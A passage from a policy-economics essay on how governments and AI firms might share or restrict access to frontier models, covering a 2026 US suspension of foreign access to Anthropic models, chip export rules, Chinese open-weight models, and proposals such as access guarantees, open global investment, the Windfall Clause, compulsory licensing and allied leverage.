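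The order also created costs for customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might send a request to either model, and to check which foreign employees could use it. Switching to another model could require companies to review data rules and their promises to clients again. The firm recommended similar preparation for controls on any frontier model, so some of these costs continued after the order ended.

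A hypothetical example shows why a loss of trust might not appear in sales. Suppose a European bank gains 100 a year from an American model and would gain 80 from an open model on its own servers. Suddenly losing the American model would cost it 200. The bank should use the American model if it puts the yearly chance of a cut-off below 10%. If the June order raises its estimate from 2% to 15%, the American model is worth only 70 a year, and the bank should switch to the open one.

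But the bank may be able to pay 5 a year to keep the open model ready as a backup, which would reduce the damage from a cut-off to 50. At a 15% risk, the American model with a backup is worth 87.5, so the bank stays with its supplier and buys the backup. At a 2% risk, the backup would not have been worth its price. The order would then have led the bank to buy a backup, but Anthropic would have lost no sales, at least until the backup became good enough to replace Anthropic's model.

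European governments seem to have reacted in roughly this way. The European Commission told reporters on 1 July that it wanted to step up talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments would work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to such governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

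The issue also caused tension around the NATO summit in Ankara on 7–8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European allies as frustrated by Washington's changes of course, but expected the official programme to barely mention them. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. In a US government test, the model had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. Allies would want such a model to check their own systems, while Washington would worry about who else could use it on American ones.

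Excluding allies can also make the holder less safe. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence about a model's risks and does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis, such as a financial crash. A bank failure in London could hurt New York, so the United States would share in the benefit of protecting London's banks. Chatham House adds that limiting a model just before release doesn't slow its development.

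### Ranking countries by access to chips

A government can also control access to AI through chips. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | Few limits |
| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates | A national limit of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions |
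| Third | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule favoured allies over rivals but didn't treat all allies equally. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second group, although goods move freely between them and the other ten. Governments in that group could double their limit by agreeing to American security conditions. The rule therefore offered more access to governments that reduced the threat, much as nuclear suppliers offered reactors to countries that accepted inspections.

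The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start. It said the rule stifled American innovation and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Because the limits never took effect, nobody can know whether they would have driven countries to other suppliers. The withdrawal also removed a planned legal category for model weights. Harvard Law Review gives this as one reason the department had no ready-made rule to apply to Fable 5 a year later.

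Individual deals replaced the groups. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each approval exceeded the basic limit that the old rule would have set for a whole country. These governments could offer the holder cheap energy and very large investments, which most countries can't.

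In July 2025 President Trump also created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from government lenders. The program aims to make American technology the standard before China's takes hold. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the June order undercut this plan, because the United States can't export a complete package while refusing foreigners its best models.

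### Pax Silica

The United States also needs other countries' products. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of these chips, and China dominates the refining of many critical minerals. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain.

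The European Union joined in late June 2026, when the order on Fable 5 was still in force or had barely ended. Reiners (2026) describes the bargaining in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. The EU's top digital official, Roberto Viola, mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get one.

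American AI depends on ASML's machines, which Europe controls, but withholding them would hurt ASML and leave Europe short of chips too. The threat would therefore be hard to believe and, like the unattractive outside options in Muthoo's account, would do little to improve Europe's terms. Europe did protect its right to decide on its own exports, but Washington gave up much less by accepting this than it would have by promising access to models it hasn't yet built.

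The United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest billions but still could not be sure of access to the next model, wanted something similar. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls on AI "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Selling older chips to China

The United States has loosened its limits on selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. Under a rule issued the next month, the Commerce Department reviews export applications case by case. An independent laboratory has to test the chips, and sales to China can't exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the same product in the United States. The rule kept the ban on selling China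 the newer Blackwell chips.

According to Reiners, the administration reasoned that refusing to sell would only hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Britain's machine makers made the same argument about Belgium. The strength of the argument depends on how good the rival's substitute is and how many the rival can make. In June 2025 Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If that was right, a large order of H200s would mostly add to China's computing power rather than replace Huawei's chips, at least in the short run.

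The Chinese government doesn't always want what the United States offers. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier American rules, and in July it allowed them again. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly to protect demand for Chinese chips. A Chinese company that relied on the H20 could have lost its supply twice in a year, which made Huawei a safer choice even if its chips were worse.

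### What China offers other countries

China's government presents itself as the country that shares AI. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China also offers training and joint research, and countries that host such projects may later buy Chinese equipment or support Chinese technical standards.

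China's most useful offer so far comes from its companies, which release open-weight models that nobody can switch off once a customer has downloaded them. After June, this gave them an advantage even over a better American model. Reiners thinks the Chinese models may prove irresistible to Europeans, who have only recently come to see Chinese technology as a security risk.

China shares chips much less freely than model weights. Kessler expected Huawei to deliver most or all of its 2025 production inside China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement soon afterwards. The difference makes sense because China can share weights and still use them, whereas every chip it exports is one fewer for its own developers. A country that downloads a Chinese model will therefore often run it on American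 chips and remain partly dependent on Washington. It is still less dependent than it would be with hosted access, because chips already in a data centre normally keep working after the seller stops deliveries.

### Allies, substitutes and trust

The United States treated allies better than rivals on chips, but for 18 days it made no distinction between them on Anthropic's best models. Officials may have treated everybody alike simply because their only quick tool was a worldwide licence requirement. Reiners also calls the order a kneejerk reaction and doubts that the White House meant to coerce Europe, because it could do that without shutting down American companies. Kroenig's finding that militarily strong states were less willing to give nuclear help could also help explain the order, but it concerned weapons that could deter an invasion, whereas Fable 5 was a public product with its hacking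 abilities blocked.

The order in which access returned fits the theory better. American organisations regained access first, followed by the general public everywhere, with safeguards. Foreign partners waited longest for the version without safeguards. A government would choose this order if it valued its own defence most and worried most about losing control of the strongest version. China was not included at any stage because Anthropic doesn't sell there.

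Excluded users had good substitutes for ordinary work, since they could go back to Opus 4.8 or use models from OpenAI and China. They had fewer for the strongest hacking abilities, though the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Zhipu's open model narrowed the gap in September. If Zhipu's model had come out three months earlier, foreign governments would have lost much less from the June order, and the United States would have had less reason to exclude them.

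The withdrawal may have made later American offers less believable, but this is harder to judge. European officials asked for guarantees, and the EU and Canada are looking to explore alternatives together, as one would expect after a loss of trust. Brookings compares the June order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which also made allies doubt American technology companies. But Europe already wanted more independence before June, partly because of chip controls under two presidents. The order may have added urgency to plans that European governments would have pursued anyway.

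No similar group of allies kept its access in June, so there is nothing to compare Europe's behaviour with. A single suspension of less than three weeks can't show what a permanent one would do, and governments that start building their own models and data centres will need years to finish them. Contracts will provide earlier evidence. If European ministries and banks renewing theirs in 2027 accept worse models in return for copies they can keep, or demand penalties for a sudden cut-off, those terms will show how much the loss of trust in the United States matters to them.

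## Policies that could make inclusion pay

A policy can make inclusion worthwhile by raising one of the gains in the six-term rule or lowering one of the costs. The table groups the main proposals by the term they change.

| Term in the rule | Policies that change it |
|---|---|
| Fees and network gains | Guaranteed access, notice before withdrawal, licensed second suppliers |
| Retaliation avoided | Shares for outsiders, benefits in return for restraint, penalties for refusing access, allied control of key supplies |
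| Compute given up | Data centres that allies build for the holder |
| Profits lost to imitation, added threat | Hosted access, user checks, monitoring |

### Promises that outsiders can rely on

Customers will pay more for a model they expect to keep. In the European bank example, the American model was worth 100 a year with no risk of a cut-off, and 87.5 at a 15% yearly risk once the bank had paid for a backup. Suppose the bank could count on 90 days' notice, which would reduce the damage from a cut-off to 50 even without a backup. At the same risk, the model would then be worth 92.5, and the supplier could charge up to 5 more a year.

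Reiners proposes that the United States guarantee Europe access to its AI technology. Washington wants European help in breaking China's hold on critical minerals, and fear of losing access to American AI pushes Europe towards other suppliers. American officials have shown little interest. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, dismissed Europe's wish for technological independence as backward without discussing why Europe wants it.

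Notice before withdrawal would address a narrower complaint in the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*, that the June suspension came without warning. But if a model is dangerous, 90 days' notice gives attackers 90 days to use it. A guarantee could therefore promise notice for ordinary business use while letting the government block particular users or abilities immediately. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also calls for steps short of a shutdown.

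A harder problem is that the government making the promise can also break it. Granados Hernández, in *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, warns that "trusted partner" status would be a privilege Washington could remove at will. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* distinguishes the power to cut off a service from the power to make an American provider hand over data it holds abroad. Contracts and product design can reduce a customer's exposure to both, but no guarantee puts an American-owned system beyond the US government's reach. Even the threat of being cut off can do damage. Lawfare describes how MBaer, a Swiss bank, went into liquidation when it faced losing access to dollars under a US measure that was never finalised.

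A promise is more believable if breaking it is expensive. Suppose the United States placed a deposit of 40 with a neutral party, which would pay it to Europe after an unjustified cut-off. The United States would then keep its word in a trade dispute where cutting Europe off would gain it 20, but not in a war where doing so would gain it 500. Such a guarantee protects allies against everyday bullying, which may be enough to keep a bank as a customer, but it does much less for an army.

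A licensed second supplier offers stronger protection. A European company could keep a copy of an American model's weights and start selling access if the original service stopped. The main objection is that the weights could be stolen. The holder could reduce this risk by encrypting them and dividing the key among several parties, so that none could unlock them alone. The licence would also have to include new versions as the holder released them, because if open models are only four to seven months behind, a year-old copy may be no better than a free download.

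### Shares in the company

A foreigner who owns part of an AI company gains from its success even without permission to use its models. Bostrom (2025) builds a proposal on this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Under the proposal, one or more companies would develop it under a host government's safety rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already comes close to this.

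In the most detailed version, private investors, national investment funds and foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares in a single American company, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Every share would carry a claim on profits, but shares would come with one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, while the other two kinds might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would put many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promise.

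The voting rules matter a great deal because a company whose shares carry unequal votes could pay foreigners most of its profits and still let a handful of founders decide who may use its models. If 90% of the shares had one vote each, 9% had ten and 1% had a thousand, the owners of that last 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be spread widely.

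Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare the plan with a project owned by the US government. The coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in the national project and everyone else had none, it would be about 0.96. For ownership of shares worldwide, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is therefore more equal than the national project, but still very unequal. Governments and charities could reduce the inequality by buying shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

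Shares can also give a rival state a reason not to attack. Suppose a rival owns 20% of a company that will be worth 1,000, so destroying the company's data centres would cost the rival 200. The rival would leave the company alone if it expected the project to cost it 100 in lost trade, but would attack if it expected to lose its independence, which it valued at 500. Foreign ownership could therefore ease an economic rivalry but leave a military one unresolved.

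Broad ownership of the AI company could also make wide access more profitable for its owners. A pension fund with shares in the AI company and thousands of others would gain if they all used the model, so it might favour lower prices and more customers than the founders would. The fund would have what Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, because it would gain from a growing economy through dividends, as a ruler does through taxes.

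A government with a powerful enough AI could take the foreigners' shares. Bostrom answers that powerful people in the host country would also own shares, and that seizing foreign property would weaken the laws protecting their own. This is a good reply as long as courts and investors still constrain the government. Bostrom also considers the plan more realistic than a project run by the United Nations, because those who now hold power and money have reason to accept it. AI companies need outside investors today, so they gain by selling the shares.

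### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise money to people who own no shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that companies sign a commitment, long before they have the money, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of world output.

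| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company with $50 billion in profits would owe nothing, while one with $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, $200 billion of it from the third bracket. A company that thinks it has a 1% chance of ever earning that much can sign at little expected cost and immediately gain goodwill with its staff and with governments.

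A company that agreed to such a clause might still not pay. If it earned 2% of world output, it could afford excellent lawyers to fight the clause, and it could also avoid paying without breaking it. It might spend all its revenue on more compute and report no profit, or keep its best model for its own projects and let their value grow inside the business. A better clause would count growth in the company's value as well as its reported profit, and would name beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it.

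In any case, the clause does little to widen access. Suppose a company would earn 100 by selling its model and 120 by keeping it. If it had to give away 20% of either amount, it would be left with 80 from selling or 96 from keeping, so it would still keep the model. The clause does share the money earned by excluding others, and that helps people who need money more than they need AI.

### Benefits in return for restraint

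Governments can exchange benefits directly for commitments. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits depend on compliance with safety standards, and note that partnerships on these terms could also help enforce export controls. For example, the United States might give an ally monitored use of an unreleased model if the ally agreed to stop dangerous AI tools from spreading.

Suppose the ally gains 30 from access and loses 20 by keeping the commitment. The United States gains 25 from the ally's restraint and loses 10 by providing access. Overall, the ally gains 10 and the United States gains 15. The same offer would not persuade a rival to end its frontier programme if that programme were worth 200 to it. Monitored access can secure modest commitments, but to get a rival to end its programme, the United States would have to offer something much larger and harder to withdraw,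 such as training methods, chips or a say in how the United States uses its own systems.

This follows from Stafford and Trager's result that a laggard will distrust benefits that leave it further behind. This also means the most important bargains are the most dangerous for the holder, because they require it to give up some of its power. The two sides could proceed in stages, with the rival pausing its programme but keeping its chips and staff so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

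The three options that Dennis and colleagues describe suit different countries. Money or development aid is the safest offer to a poor country that mainly needs electricity and internet connections, and they recommend starting with digital infrastructure now. Access to a finished model suits an ally with hospitals and companies ready to apply it. Development resources such as chips and training methods would be the most attractive offer to a state that wants its own programme, but also the riskiest.

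One difficulty is that nobody will make concessions for something they can already buy. Dennis and colleagues point out that the leading chatbots are available in most countries and that markets may spread the benefits without an agreement. Governments can bargain only with what markets don't supply, so restricted models and scarce chips give them the most leverage. A second difficulty is coercion, since a poor country might have to accept policies against its interests to keep its hospitals running. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to help set the rules. That would help most if the terms also prevented the supplier from adding new demands later.

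*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips to reward countries for regulating frontier AI. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certification from importing the most advanced chips. Chips are a strong bargaining tool because few companies make them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that the nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

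The plan weakens as other suppliers appear, because a country that can buy good enough chips from Huawei has less reason to accept inspectors. The United States also has less to offer China when it sells it H200s without such conditions, though it still holds back its newest chips and can trade access to them. Belfield also acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers could train frontier models with less compute or across many scattered sites.

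### Making access safer

Hosted access, user checks and monitoring reduce the two costs that depend on what outsiders do with a model. Suppose 1,000 honest customers would each pay $100,000, and ten attackers hidden among them would each do an expected $15 million of damage. Selling to everyone would bring in $100 million and do $150 million of harm, so a seller that counted the damage in full would refuse to sell. Now suppose a check costs $5 million, stops eight of the attackers and drives away 50 honest customers. Sales fall to $95 million and harm to $30 million, which leaves a gain of $60 million after paying for the check, so even an imperfect check can make selling worthwhile.

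In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy expert Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of a South Korean company that wanted a restricted model like those in Project Glasswing. The company would have to meet security standards, probably set in Washington, for its computer systems and its ties to China. Leicht thinks that once a company had passed, officials would not find it hard to make an exception for an ally.

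Checks can also exclude people. A large bank has staff to complete an application, while a village clinic doesn't, so the organisations with the weakest defences may be the last to get help. Governments could pay for the clinic's checks or let a national health service apply once for all its clinics. Checks are also less effective against determined copiers, who can open fraudulent accounts.

Monitoring also makes the service less attractive to the customer, because the records that help a holder catch attackers may contain a manufacturer's designs and prices. Keeping those records in the customer's own country would help, but running the model there too would put the holder's model weights abroad, where they could be stolen. No arrangement fully protects both the customer's data and the holder's weights.

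### Evidence on compulsory licensing

A government can order a holder to include outsiders. The best evidence on the effects of such orders comes from patents. During the First World War the United States seized the patents of German companies, and afterwards it licensed them to American ones. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) uses data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions patented in the United States between 1875 and 1939. It compares narrow technical fields in which Americans received a licence to at least one German patent with fields in which they received none. American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the licensed fields. The increase took years to appear, probably because the patents left out much of what a chemist needed to know.

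In a 2017 follow-up, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28% in the affected fields. So losing the patents doesn't seem to have discouraged German inventors, perhaps because they now faced American competitors. But the seizure was an unexpected result of a war, and companies that expected to lose every future invention might well invest less.

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, is a closer comparison because it was a domestic monopolist. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, and the effect lasted. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

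But the order had no effect in telephone equipment, the market that had prompted the case. Bell still owned the telephone network and bought equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free had almost nobody to sell to. The settlement also kept Bell out of most other industries, where newcomers could use its inventions without having to compete with it.

An order to license an AI model could fail in the same way. A company licensed to run a leading model would still need chips and customers, and the holder might control both through its data centres and office software. The order would probably help most in fields the holder has not entered, where it also has the most reason to license voluntarily.

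AI models also differ from patents because their weights are secret, whereas a patent is public and a licence only gives permission to use it. An order to share a model would therefore have to make the company hand over the weights or provide hosted access on fair terms. Handing over the weights increases the risk of misuse, while hosted access needs a regulator who can detect slow service and hidden favours. A government can also enforce such an order only where it has legal power. The United States could seize German patents because they were rights under American law, but Germany today has no such power over weights on a server in Virginia.

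### Antitrust and openness rules

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments act before one company dominates AI. Their proposals include price regulation, public financing of competitors, a public alternative to private models, and requirements for democratic governance. Goldstein and Salib answer that governments should do nothing about market power in AI, at least for now. They argue that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, as patents do, and that competition in AI is already fierce.

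The licensing studies are some evidence against this argument, since neither found that sharing old inventions reduced innovation. But both concern a single order that covered inventions companies had already made. A standing duty to share every new model would reduce the reward for building the next one. A government could compromise by requiring a holder to share a model only after a fixed period, perhaps a year, or only if no competitor had caught up by then. The second condition would address Goldstein and Salib's objection in a competitive market, because the duty would never take effect there.

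Governments can also reward openness. The EU AI Act frees open-source models from some disclosure duties, which in effect penalises closed ones. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a rule changes how open a developer chooses to be. In the paper, a developer picks a level of openness between 0 and 1, a specialist company adapts the AI model to a particular field, and the two bargain over the revenue. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, but the developer gives up licence income and gains only some reputation in return. A regulator sets the openness required and a penalty for falling short.

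The table shows how the rules affect a weak model (performance 0.1) and a strong one (performance 1). The figures for the case with no rule come from Qiu and colleagues, and the others come from applying their formulas to hypothetical rules.

| Base model | Openness required | Penalty | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No rule | None | 0.05 | 0.05 | Stays closed |
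| Weak | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Opens |
| Strong | No rule | None | 0.49 | 0.49 | Stays closed |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Stays closed |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | Opens |
| Strong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Withdraws |

With the weak model, both companies gain from the rule because the specialist improves the product so much. The developer would not have opened the model voluntarily, because under the original revenue split it would have borne the cost of opening and received too little of the benefit. With the strong model, a moderate penalty makes both companies poorer and the model stays closed. A penalty nearly as large as all the revenue opens the model, but the developer loses 0.38 while the specialist gains only 0.04. A rule that demands too much drives the developer out of the market.

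These results suggest that exemptions from paperwork will not persuade the holder of a clearly superior model to open it. Such exemptions may work on developers further behind, many of which already have reasons to publish their weights. Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers and the risk of misuse. Competition would probably make developers more willing to open their models, while the risk of misuse would give the regulator a reason not to want them opened.

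### Making allies hard to do without

Countries that can't order a foreign company to share can try to become useful to it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposes that they build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to any model on sale in the United States. A country that could supply a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could make a good offer, since big data centres usually take 18 to 24 months. The extra capacity would reduce the compute term, so the holder would have less reason to turn customers away.

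Leicht would rather make such deals with companies than with the US government, which can reopen them over an unrelated dispute. The United States brought food standards into its talks with Britain on a technology agreement. A company with contracts and chips at stake abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of its host countries. Lobbying might help when officials are considering favouring American businesses. Leicht acknowledges that it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, when Americans lost the model too. No existing deal that Leicht describes contains a firm guarantee of access, so the idea is still untested.

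The second part of the plan concerns industry. AI may design a drug or a robot, but somebody has to test the drug and build the robot, and Europe, Japan and South Korea do this work well. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* argues that an ally's contribution should be valuable enough to stop a great power from exploiting the ally's dependence on its models. Chatham House similarly suggests that countries specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until others can't do without them.

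The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would leave Europe weaker. She describes the plan as moving Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory (*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, 2026). She adds that a model built into a manufacturer's systems would take in its trade secrets, prices and contracts (*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, 2026). Whoever has better alternatives gets the larger share of the profit, and a factory built around one company's model soon has no alternatives. Europe has been through this with app stores, which needed apps but could do without any particular developer.

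Suppose a machine builder gains 100 a year from an American model and 80 from an open one. The American supplier can charge at most 20 more than the open model costs. After several years of integration, switching would disrupt production at a cost equivalent to 30 a year, so the supplier can charge up to 50 more. If the builder had kept its data and software in a form that other models could use, switching might cost only 5 a year, and the supplier could charge at most 25 more.

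This example supports Caffarra's warning without ruling out a deal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that countries keep enough choice and portability to avoid subordination. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, wants Europe to make the United States depend on it, and to use smaller models where those are good enough. Data centres also create a different kind of dependence from the factory, where the manufacturer has made the investment that is hard to undo. Once an AI company has filled a building in Norway with chips, it can't easily move them, and Norway controls the electricity. That gives the host country some leverage until the chips grow old.

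Leicht and Caffarra disagree most about how much Europe would lose without the best American models. Caffarra points to open-weight models that have narrowed the gap. Leicht doubts that followers will stay close if leading companies stop releasing what followers copy, and thinks the lead might grow to 12 months. If open models remain about six months behind, most manufacturers can refuse a bad offer without losing much. If the gap widens, refusing does them more harm, but accepting without a way out also becomes more dangerous.

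Allies could bargain together. *The Future's Not Set* describes a proposal by Judith Dada to combine Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The United States might break up such a coalition by offering its members separate deals. Allies sometimes resist American plans, as Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports. Agreeing on what to demand instead is harder.

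The allies' most ambitious alternative is to build their own frontier model. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion. He doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share today. The United States presumably shares this doubt, so threatening to build a model does little to improve the allies' terms.

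### Acting while holders still need outsiders

Leicht's strategy can work only for a limited time. According to the same summary, the United States will rebuild the capacity at home if allies don't modernise their factories. Better AI could speed that up by designing the missing machines and running the plants. Allies would then lose their leverage. The extra fees that make guarantees worthwhile would also disappear, because a holder that no longer wanted customers' money would lose nothing by breaking its guarantees. Trading benefits for restraint would fail too if outsiders could no longer compete with the holder, attack it or withhold anything it needed.

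Compulsory licensing would last longer, but only while the government was stronger than the company. If the government were the holder, foreigners could not expect it to order itself to include them. Shares and windfall payments would work only while courts could still make the holder pay. Outsiders therefore need to secure these rights while AI companies are still raising money from them and nobody knows which company or country will lead. Four equally placed companies might all sign a windfall clause today, since each has only a one-in-four chance of being the one that pays. Once one company is clearly ahead, it would have little reason to sign because it would expect to be the one paying.

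Rights on paper protect outsiders only if they can be enforced. Outsiders would be safer with things the holder can't easily take back, such as downloaded weights, chips in their own data centres, or a second supplier with a working copy. Bostrom mentions a stronger possibility, in which several parties hold keys and a minimum number of them could together disable critical AI hardware. A country would need to insist on this before the holder installed the hardware, and check that the holder had no other machines. It would also have to trust the other key holders not to shut the system down for their own advantage.

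User checks and monitoring can wait longer because they make sharing less dangerous. A holder that did not need outsiders but wished them well might still give a hospital a medical model if the hospital could not turn it into a weapon. Engineers could build these safeguards at any time, but nobody could force the holder to use them.
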